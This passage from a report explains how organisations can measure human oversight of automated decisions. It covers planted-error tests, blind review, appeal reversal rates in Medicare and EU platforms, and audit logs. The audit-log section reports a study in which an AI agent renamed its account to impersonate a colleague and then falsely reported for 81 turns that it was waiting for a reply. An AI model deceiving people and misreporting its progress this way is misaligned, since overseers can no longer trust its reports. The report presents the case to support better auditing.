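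Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the data behind the profiles were unreliable. They also found that the designers had misapplied a psychological measurement model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. A low override rate would be weak evidence that such a system was accurate. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiling, and the government dropped the system the following year.

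The most informative field study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault allowed researchers to identify many of the wrong outputs. Staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical model that the county had fitted to past cases gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time the software misread certain records as zeros, so it displayed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced for 11,802 reports up to the end of 2017.

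Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Many of the extra investigations appear justified. After an investigation, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

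Staff were less successful when the software overstated the risk. It labelled the highest-scoring cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They declined 34% of all cases with this label and 43% of those that would have scored too low for it if the data had been correct. With a catch rate of 43%, most of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation, though some may have needed a visit anyway.

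De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught errors partly because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. New employees who had always worked with a score might catch fewer errors. The overrides corrected individual cases but did not expose the underlying fault. Staff might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but they might equally have trusted that display and stopped consulting the records.

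### Which mistakes people catch

Controlled experiments can measure the catch rate directly because the researchers know every correct answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

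The catch rate depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected correct answers that looked odd. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that they needed to know an accounting distinction to verify. Since more than half of the scored figures were wrong, the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers in an ordinary office, where errors are presumably rarer, would catch a smaller share.

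Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the rest, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. An agency that adds a justification form to its override screen could see a similar drop in overrides with no change in the software.

Reviewers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The sum was small and most people could not expect to win it, so this is weak evidence about incentives in general.

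### How to run a planted-error test

An organization can run a similar experiment on its own reviewers by placing known mistakes among real cases and counting how many they catch. There is a precedent in airport security, where X-ray software can insert the image of a fake weapon into the picture of a real bag.

The test team should use appeals, complaints and audits to find mistakes the system has really made, then plant each type in roughly the proportion in which it occurs. The agency in the previous section has 400 wrong decisions a month. If its test contained only mistyped numbers, the results from Beck and colleagues suggest that it would measure a catch rate of about 82% and expect to miss 72 errors a month. But if its real errors were misread rules, a catch rate of 31% would mean it missed 276.

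Even a collection of real mistakes will be too easy, because it contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI-generated research, argues that training on human approval favours output that looks correct to people, and that the remaining errors may not resemble human ones. If so, a test built from typical clerical slips would overstate the catch rate. The team should include some subtle errors made by specialists and report the results for each type of error separately.

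Planted cases should arrive through the usual queue, in the usual format and at unpredictable times. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. Someone outside the review team should keep the list and, as Ghanem recommends, replace the cases regularly, before reviewers learn to recognize them.

The number of planted errors matters because the test can change the behaviour it measures. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people classified images of blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the remaining images. When half did, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

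An organization might plant extra errors to keep its reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the extra errors continued. To measure ordinary performance, it should plant few errors and delay the feedback. If reviewers handle 10,000 decisions a month and 4% are wrong, adding 200 errors in one month would raise the share of wrong outputs to 5.9%. Spreading them over four months would raise it to about 4.5%.

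No planted error should affect a real person. The safest test cases are invented, or are closed cases with the identifying details changed. Altering a live case is much riskier, since a missed error could stop somebody's income. The software should give each test case a marker that reviewers can't see, and block any letter, payment or referral for that case, whatever the reviewer decides. The organization should also leave test cases out of its ordinary statistics, because every planted error that reviewers catch would otherwise raise the override rate.

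Reviewers will resent a test that managers use to punish them, and may respond by rejecting anything unusual. A consultant in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* recommends sharing anonymized results with the whole team. The test should also include correct cases, to detect excessive rejection and estimate f.

### Calculating the catch rate and the hidden error rate

If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%. With n planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

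1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

This gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points, or a range from 74.5% to 85.5%. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula treats every case as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers handle most of the test and differ in how carefully they work.

The agency can now rearrange the override formula to estimate how often its software is wrong:

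p = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

With an override rate of 4.95% and f at 1%, a catch rate of 80% implies an error rate of 5%, while a catch rate of 40% would imply about 10%. The planted-error test can therefore distinguish the first two rows of the table above, which the override rate alone could not.

Sampling error in d has little effect on this result. Catch rates from 74.5% to 85.5% imply error rates between 4.7% and 5.4%. Unrealistic planted errors distort it far more. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the agency will conclude that its software's error rate is 5% when it is 10%.

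### Blind second review and recording a judgment first

A blind second review avoids this problem by using real errors. A second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer disagrees with either, a specialist settles the case. The results give estimates of p, d and f from the same cases.

The disadvantage of blind review is the time it takes. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a sample needs about 5,000 cases to include 200 errors. At six minutes each, that takes 500 hours, compared with 20 hours for 200 planted errors, and deciding a case from the beginning may well take longer than six minutes. It makes sense to use planted errors for frequent measurements and a smaller blind review to check whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

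A second reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the first, so blind review would probably not have caught Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations. The blood cell experiment illustrates why a majority vote may not help either. If three people each catch 49% of cancerous cells, independently of one another, a majority vote catches only 48.5%. Sending a case to a specialist whenever any of them raises a concern would catch 87%, but with more false alarms. Disagreements should therefore go to a specialist rather than be settled by a vote.

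Another method is to have the first reviewer record a judgment before seeing the software's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes earlier research which found that designs that force people to think first reduce over-reliance on AI, but that users like them less than easier interfaces. Ghanem suggests recording how often these first judgments differ from the software's answer. On cases with known answers, an organization can also count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment after seeing a wrong output, which measures automation bias directly.

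This method needs only one reviewer per case, but it uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Hurried reviewers may also enter a careless first guess because they know an answer is coming. Ghanem treats the benefit to independent judgment as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

Applying either method to a sample leaves time to do it properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

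### Patterns that warn of trouble

The clearest warning is a falling override rate while the error rate, measured through blind review or an audit, stays the same. Suppose overrides fall from 4.95% to 3% of outputs. If the software still errs 5% of the time and reviewers still override 1% of correct outputs, the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 41%, and missed errors have roughly tripled. But if the error rate has halved to 2.5%, reviewers could still be catching 80% of errors. A manager can't tell these situations apart without measuring the error rate separately.

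A falling catch rate on planted errors of similar difficulty is a warning even if the override rate is steady, because the software can be making more errors while reviewers are missing a larger share of them. An override rate that stays flat after a software update known to have introduced mistakes is also suspicious. A falling override rate is more worrying when caseloads are rising and reviews are getting shorter, and less worrying when the agency has just changed its override form or approval rules.

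Differences between reviewers' override rates can be a warning sign even when the correct answers aren't known. Suppose an office assigns cases at random, and one reviewer overrides the AI in 1% of them while another overrides it in 9%. If there are enough cases to rule out chance, at least one of the reviewers is making many mistakes. A blind review of both reviewers' cases can show which.

The reasons for overrides also matter, even when the overall rate looks normal. If many reviewers keep correcting the same field or rejecting the same kind of recommendation, they may be working around a single fault that nobody has reported, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did.

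## Appeals, complaints and reversed decisions

Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers miss. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, is easy to calculate because agencies have to count appeals anyway. However, it doesn't measure how often the agency is wrong, because it leaves out everyone who never appealed.

### From a wrong decision to a reversal

Before an agency reverses a wrong decision, the person affected must receive notice of it, understand that they can challenge it, file an appeal, get a hearing and win. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 80% of them receive a proper notice, half of those understand that they can appeal, and 5% of that half do, then 200 people appeal, or 2% of those wrongly refused. If all 200 get a hearing and 80% win, the agency reverses 160 decisions and 9,840 errors stand.

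If the people who newly understood the letter appealed as often as the others, making it clear to everyone would add 160 reversals, compared with only 40 from making the tribunal perfectly accurate.

Poor explanations can also produce needless appeals. Some applicants for Australian citizenship withdrew their appeals once officials explained in more detail why the Department of Home Affairs had refused them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman took this as a sign that the department should explain more at the start. Cost and delay can also affect whether people appeal. Appeals to Australia's main review tribunal are free for welfare and disability support, but in some other divisions the fee was between A$1,121 and A$3,496 in late 2024. Cases took 38 weeks on average, a long time for someone without an income.

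### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

If an agency made only 200 wrong decisions and received an appeal against every one, it would report the same 200 appeals and 160 reversals as the agency above. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 80% reversal rate whether an agency made 200 errors or 10,000.

The share of appeals that succeed also tends to overstate how often an agency is wrong, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, for example, private insurers run health plans for Americans on Medicare, the public program for older and disabled people, and require doctors to get approval in advance (prior authorization) for many treatments. Between 2014 and 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and doctors appealed. But the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization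 Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimated, from a random sample of denials from June 2019, that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because they come from different years and the 75% also covers refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence available. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the reversal rate as an estimate of the error rate.

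A low appeal rate is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that decisions are good or that appealing is hard. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed 1.5% of prior authorization denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance rides and won 26.3% of those appeals. The difference could arise because only the strongest equipment cases were appealed, or because equipment denials were wrong more often.

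### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

The remedy is to draw a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and have experts decide them again. Then

total errors ≈ reversals + (share of the sample that is wrong × number of unappealed decisions)

Suppose the 10,000 people in the example were among 100,000 whom the agency refused, and that nobody with a correct refusal appealed. An audit of 500 of the 99,800 unappealed refusals would find about 49 wrong, or 9.8%, which implies about 9,780 errors. Adding the 160 reversals gives 9,940. This is about 60 short of 10,000, mostly because it omits the 40 people who deserved to win their appeals but lost. The audit's margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true total could plausibly be from 7,300 to 12,500. Across that range, appeals correct only about 1 to 2% of the errors.

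The inspector general's study is a good model, although it sampled from all denials, including appealed ones. It drew 250 prior authorization denials from the 12,273 that 15 large insurers issued in one week. Coding experts checked them against the rules, and doctors read the medical records when the decision depended on medical need. If a doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to reach agreement.

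An audit like this can also find causes. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rules contained no such restriction. Other insurers asked for records they already had. In a parallel sample of refused payments, a programming error had misrouted a $108 physical therapy claim. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general requested the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

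However, auditors need a clear standard. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not determine whether some of the insurers' extra criteria broke the rules, because Medicare's guidance on such criteria was too vague. The 13% therefore represents requests that traditional Medicare would probably have approved, rather than proven violations.

### What the current Medicare Advantage figures show

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. If even one in ten of the 3.6 million unappealed denials was wrong, that would be about 360,000 more errors. Some insurers use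 AI to review requests, but the published figures do not show which decisions it influenced.

The reversal rate can change little even when denials rise sharply. Between 2023 and 2024, requests rose by 6%, while denials rose by more than a quarter, from about 3.2 million to 4.1 million. The share of denials that people appealed barely changed, and the reversal rate stayed above 80%, as it had every year since 2019. Someone watching only those two percentages would have missed the increase in denials, although the number of reversals must have grown by roughly a quarter too.

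Insurers also vary widely around the national averages. CVS Health members appealed 19.9% of denials, while Kaiser members appealed 1.6%. Unlike most insurers, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its low rate may partly reflect doctors and the insurer resolving disagreements before a denial. Centene denied 12.3% of requests, one of the highest rates, and reversed 95.5% of the denials that members appealed. High denial and reversal rates together justify an earlier audit than either would alone.

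Reversal rates also differ by type of care. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. The reversal rate was 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with insurers ranging from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association's summary of a companion report. An insurer's overall reversal rate could therefore change simply because its members needed different types of care.

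Medicare has not collected the data needed to separate these effects nationally. Insurers report totals for each contract, with no breakdown by service. A 2026 pilot is collecting more detail, and the HHS Office of Inspector General has recommended recording the service and the contractor for every request.

### Backlogs and old cases

An organization should track four measures separately: appeals per decision, the backlog of open appeals, the age of the oldest open appeals, and the number of reversals made for the same reason. Appeals per decision can stay flat while the backlog grows if the number of decisions rises or the appeals office loses staff.

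Each month the backlog changes by the number of new appeals minus the number closed. If an office receives 500 appeals a month and closes 400, it will be 1,200 behind after a year. Raising its output to 500 will stop the growth but leave the 1,200 waiting. If closures exceed arrivals, the time to clear the backlog is

backlog / (closures per month − arrivals per month)

To clear 1,200 cases in a year the office must close 600 a month, half as many again as before.

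The Ombudsman's guide gives figures for appeals to the Australian tribunal over the 11 months to May 2024. The figures cover all kinds of decisions, most of which may have involved no automation, but the arithmetic is the same for automated decisions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Agency whose decision people appealed | New cases | Closed | Open | Change in backlog | Time to clear at that pace |
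|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Home Affairs | 26,915 | 22,049 | 59,949 | +4,866 | Never |
| National Disability Insurance Agency | 3,593 | 3,677 | 2,754 | −84 | 30 years |
| Services Australia (welfare payments) | 9,068 | 10,682 | 2,484 | −1,614 | 17 months |

The disability agency's backlog was shrinking, but too slowly to matter. The tribunal would have needed about 30 months to close its open Home Affairs cases, even if no new ones had arrived. The median Home Affairs case it closed had taken 127 weeks, or about 29 months.

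The median time to close a case can mislead because it leaves out cases that are still open. If an office closes 300 simple appeals within a month and sets aside 100 difficult ones, its median will look good however long the difficult ones wait. The office should also report the age of its oldest open cases and how many cases have passed the deadline.

Comcare, the Australian government's workers' compensation agency, paid special attention to cases more than 12 months old and tried to settle disputes early. It credits this approach with reducing its open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023. Less than a year later, the tribunal's own count for Comcare was 1,322, presumably because it used a wider definition. A backlog trend is meaningful only if each count includes the same kinds of cases. A backlog can also fall because people have stopped appealing.

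### Medicare's WISeR program

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program. In six states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, including spinal steroid injections and nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial. The companies must respond within 72 hours, and CMS warns in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that missing this deadline will lead to corrective action.

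Much of what is public about the program's performance comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the first 1,000 pages of records, and EFF released more than 800 more in October. The records include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, on February 6 that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. These signals appeared within weeks of the launch, long before appeals could have produced a meaningful reversal rate.

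On February 27, CMS wrote to Arizona's contractor, Zyter, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. People cannot easily challenge a decision they have not received, so a low number of appeals from Arizona in those weeks would not have been evidence that the decisions were correct. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to EFF. That would also have kept appeals close to zero, however accurate the software was.

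The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took responsibility and told CMS that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter called its problems technical and said that they had not affected clinical review. CMS set deadlines and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. There is evidence elsewhere of harm from delay. According to Sen. Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's medical system reported in April that approvals took 15 to 20 days instead of one to three, and that almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections as a result.

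The accuracy of the denials is harder to judge. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington State, denied more requests than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's denial patterns in a March letter, but its later enforcement action concerned missed deadlines rather than the accuracy of the AI, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out. CMS chose these treatments because it considers them prone to waste, so a high denial rate is not by itself evidence of error.

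Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post reporting that contractors in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. By those figures, physician review reversed about 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38) without a formal appeal, so an organization that counts only formal appeals would miss these reversals.

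EFF and CMS also disagree about the contractors' incentives. The contractors receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment, and EFF argues that this rewards denials. CMS responds that it reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions and takes back the payment if someone successfully appeals. According to the records, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%.

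The effect of the penalty for a lost appeal depends on how many people appeal, and WISeR makes appealing difficult. A doctor cannot formally appeal the advance refusal. The doctor has to provide the treatment, submit the bill and wait for Medicare to deny it, according to the trade site HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*. Few practices will want to take that financial risk. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so only 1.8% of denials were reversed. If WISeR's figures are similar, contractors will keep their payment for about 98% of denials, and CMS's audits will matter far more than the threat of appeal.

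CMS had not published comprehensive figures on its Medicare prior authorization pilot by June 2026, when 31 House Democrats complained in a letter (quoted in Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). They asked for appeal rates, the reasons for dismissing requests, and the full distribution of waiting times rather than just the average.

### Complaint data under the EU Digital Services Act

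The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content less visible. The European Commission announced in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally since the law took effect, or almost 50 million. The total does not separate automated decisions from those of human moderators.

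The blogger Kieran Maynard added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found a reversal rate of 39.1%. That rate covers only the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, which leaves out 17.8 million about Google Search. Platforms also define complaints differently, and some report separate totals for advertising. A few large companies account for most of the volume, so a change in one company's reporting could move the total. For these reasons, the combined rate does not show that moderation got worse. Tracking one platform's reversal rate over time, under an unchanged definition, would be a much better warning signal.

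Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The Centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The rate is probably higher partly because only determined users go that far. The Centre complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently and did little to tell users about their rights. It received just over 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News, far fewer than the tens of millions that platforms handle themselves.

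### From repeated reversals to a repaired rule

After five successful appeals, an agency may need to correct only those five decisions, but if the tribunal rejected the same calculation in all of them, the agency needs a systemic correction. To tell these cases apart, staff must record the software version and the ground for each reversal, such as the rule, data source or missing evidence.

The Ombudsman wrote its guide partly in response to Robodebt, an automated Australian debt scheme that continued despite tribunal rulings against it. The Ombudsman found that agencies often carried out an unfavourable tribunal decision in the one case and did nothing further, even when they thought the tribunal was wrong. That may be sensible when a decision is based on one person's circumstances, but when it is based on a rule, people with identical cases get different results depending on whether they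 appealed.

The agency should then either change the rule for everyone or seek an authoritative ruling. It can appeal to a court or treat the next suitable case as a test case. The guide suggests paying for the other side's lawyer so that the tribunal hears both arguments properly. Since October 2024, the tribunal has also had a panel that issues guidance decisions, which most other tribunal members must take into account.

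An agency may still resist a tribunal's decision. In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on how Australia's Department of Social Services recalculated certain old debts. Two months later the department said it would keep reviewing those debts under its own interpretation of the law.

Settlements need the same attention as tribunal rulings. About 75% of Comcare's tribunal cases and 74% of disputes over disability support plans ended in a settlement, yet none of the four agencies the Ombudsman examined made much effort to analyse why. A settlement may follow new evidence, a clearer explanation or a bad original decision. An agency that records the grounds only for formal rulings will therefore miss most of its possible warnings, and one that settles every strong challenge may never receive a ruling. Comcare sets itself a target for the share of tribunal cases with a successful outcome,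 which could encourage staff to settle the cases they expect to lose.

The guide recommends that someone examine each decision for wider implications, and that senior executives and frontline decision-makers receive a report every quarter. Services Australia already has a branch that examines decisions this way before passing them on for action. But software that makes 10,000 decisions a month can apply a faulty rule 30,000 times between quarterly reports, so staff should tell the people who maintain it as soon as they notice repeated reversals on the same ground.

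After the repair, reversals on that ground should fall, while appeals on other grounds should continue at about the same rate. If all appeals fall together, the agency should check whether its letters are still arriving.

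## Audit logs and delays in finding and reporting errors

An audit log records how the software and the officials reached each decision. Staff need this log to trace a run of successful appeals to one faulty rule. An organization can check at any time how many of its decisions have a usable log. It can also measure how long its errors go unnoticed, but that is harder to do accurately.

### What a log must contain

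Someone who had no part in a decision should be able to work out what happened from the log. This requires the log to record six items, shown here for the Belfast parent whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended.

| Item | What HMRC would need to record |
|---|---|
| Input | The journeys in the passenger data, as they stood on the day of the match |
| System version | The matching rule in use, and how many months of travel it covered |
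| Output | The recommendation to open an enquiry |
| Reviewer action | Which records the official opened, and whether the official accepted the recommendation |
| Reason | Why the official thought the parent had moved abroad |
| Final result | The dates of the suspension and of any reinstatement |

A version entry on each case would have exposed HMRC's unplanned switch to five years of travel data to anyone who compared two cases.

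An audit log has to store a copy of the input, because the original data may change. If a clerk corrects an address after a wrong decision, the database will show the right address and the decision will seem to have no explanation. In Allegheny County, researchers could identify the faulty risk scores only because they had both the scores that staff saw and the data to recalculate them.

An audit log should record the reviewer's action separately from the final result, because the result may not follow from that action. For Australia's automatic benefit cancellations, a log with a single "decision" field would have attributed a cancellation to an official even though no official had considered it.

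An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files and sending messages, and the audit log needs an entry for each one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An auditor who saw only the last status message would not learn about the renamed account.

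The log should also identify the component that produced each output. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

Besanson proposes a stricter test for agents that work under legal or other limits. For each logged action, an auditor should be able to determine which limits applied, where the software checked them, what the check found and how the software responded. An agent could pass this test and still do harm, because the test covers only logged actions. A log can also show perfect compliance with a wrong rule, as a log of the Australian cancellations would have.

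### Measuring log coverage

Log coverage is the share of automated decisions whose records are complete enough to reconstruct what happened. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, logs 90% of them, and completes 70% of those logs. Its log coverage is 63%, or 6,300 decisions. If auditors then examine 5% of the complete logs, they check 315 decisions, about 3% of the total:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.0315

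If an agency only wants more usable checks, hiring auditors to double the share of decisions examined would give the most: 630, compared with 450 from completing every existing log and 350 from logging every decision. But auditors can choose which decisions to examine, while staff handling an appeal or a newly discovered fault have to examine particular ones. Staff could not establish what happened in 3,700 of this agency's 10,000 decisions, however many auditors they had.

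Decisions with missing or partial logs may be wrong more often than those with complete logs. Software that loses its connection to a database, for example, may get a decision wrong and fail to log it for the same reason. Suppose 37% of decisions have missing or partial logs, and 6% of those are wrong, compared with 3% of the rest. An audit of only the complete logs would find an error rate of about 3%, when the rate across all decisions is 4.1%. Some of the audit sample should therefore come from decisions with missing or partial logs. Staff can try to reconstruct these from letters and payment records.

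To measure coverage, the agency needs a list separate from the log, such as every payment that stopped or every letter that went out, because a sample drawn from the log would leave out the missing decisions. It can draw 200 cases from this list at random and ask someone from another team to reconstruct each decision. If that person succeeds with 126, coverage is 63%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. An organization with many automated systems first needs a list of the systems, which some governments publish as an algorithm register.

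### Five dates and four delays

Five dates are worth recording for each error: when it occurred, when someone in the organization discovered it, when staff stopped it from causing further harm (containment), when they reported it, and when they repaired both the wrong decisions and whatever produced them. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations show how far apart these dates can be.

| Delay | From | To | Australian cancellations |
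|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Occurrence | Discovery | About 17 months for the earliest errors |
| Containment delay | Discovery | Containment | Almost 10 months |
| Reporting delay | Discovery | Notice to the people affected | About 21 months |
| Repair delay | Discovery | Repair | Incomplete after two years, when 604 of 964 people had received money |

The containment delay is the least excusable of these, because a manager can pause software before anyone understands the fault. Its length therefore depends mostly on whether someone has the authority and willingness to stop the system. If the 985 cancellations came at an even rate, roughly 360 of them happened after the department had learned of the problem.

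Measuring detection delay accurately depends on the quality of the logs, because staff have to work out when an error began. The Australian agencies could date theirs from the change in the law. If a fault comes from an unrecorded software update, the organization may never learn when it began, and will probably estimate a date that is too late.

The events do not always happen in this order. A bank may block a mistaken payment by chance and discover the mistake weeks later, or an agency may warn claimants before it has found the cause. Recording the date of each event and calculating the delays afterwards avoids forcing such cases into a fixed sequence.

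Finding an error also does little good if the response doesn't fix it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of AI agents, and in 31% of them an agent or a tool had flagged a problem. The response did not remove the error in any of those runs. An organization that counts only alerts would record these runs as successes.

### Why recent months look safer than they were

Suppose an agency makes 100 errors every month. Staff find 50 of them in the month they occur, 25 the month after, 15 in the third month and the last 10 in the fourth. At the end of June, its records show the following.

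| Month of the error | Found so far | Share usually found by this age | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| May | 75 | 75% | 100 |
| June | 50 | 50% | 100 |

In the second column, errors appear to have halved since March only because there has been less time to find the later ones.

To adjust for late discoveries, the agency divides the number of errors found so far by the share that staff usually find by that age, which it can calculate from older months. If the true number of errors in June had jumped to 160, staff would have found about 80 by the end of the month. That is still fewer than the 100 for March, so an unadjusted chart would not show the increase. Dividing 80 by 0.5, the share usually found by then, gives 160. Insurers use much the same method to estimate claims for accidents that customers have not yet reported.

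The estimate for the newest month is imprecise because the adjustment magnifies chance variation. With 100 errors in a typical month, the adjusted figure for June could easily be from about 70 to 130. A manager should wait for a second month of data before treating a small rise as real.

Overload causes a more serious problem, because the adjustment assumes that staff find errors as quickly as they used to, and overloaded staff probably don't. If only a quarter of June's errors came to light in the first month, 100 errors would appear as 25, and the adjustment would double that to 50. The adjusted chart would show an improvement just as the agency was losing its ability to catch errors. A blind second review of a sample of June's decisions would expose this, because it doesn't depend on how quickly staff usually find errors. It would also pick up errors that would otherwise never be found,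 which the adjustment leaves out.

Average detection delay has the same bias. Every June error that staff have found by the end of June took less than a month to find, so the average for June will look short. To compare months fairly, the agency can allow the same amount of time for finding each month's errors, say 90 days, and ignore errors found later.

Grouping errors by the month of discovery creates the opposite distortion. If auditors search old files and find mistakes from two years ago, the average delay for that month will jump, even though the search was a good idea.

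### When more reports are good news

Suppose staff notice and report only 30 of the agency's 100 monthly errors. The agency then introduces a shorter form and promises not to punish anyone who uses it, and reports rise to 60. The software still makes 100 errors a month, but the number that go unreported has fallen from 70 to 40. A manager who treated more incident reports as a sign of worse performance would penalize teams for this improvement.

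A rise in error reports is more likely to reflect better detection if the agency is also catching a larger share of planted errors or finding errors sooner. The severity of the newly reported errors also helps identify the cause. When reporting becomes easier, the additional reports will mostly cover minor errors that staff used to ignore, since they probably already reported serious ones. If reports of serious errors increase and the agency isn't searching harder, it is probably making more of them.

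Chan and colleagues suggest reading their measures for AI companies together. For example, more defects in AI-generated work would be a greater concern if AI were also taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, with results possibly published only as industry totals. Confidentiality would reduce the penalty for a company that looks hard for its own mistakes, but outsiders could no longer tell which company was improving.

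### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, policing and public benefits. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also tell national authorities about serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights.

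Two American states, California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models.

| Law | What it requires | Deadline | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Keep for at least six months | No. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
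| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread breach or disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice, because it depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025 |
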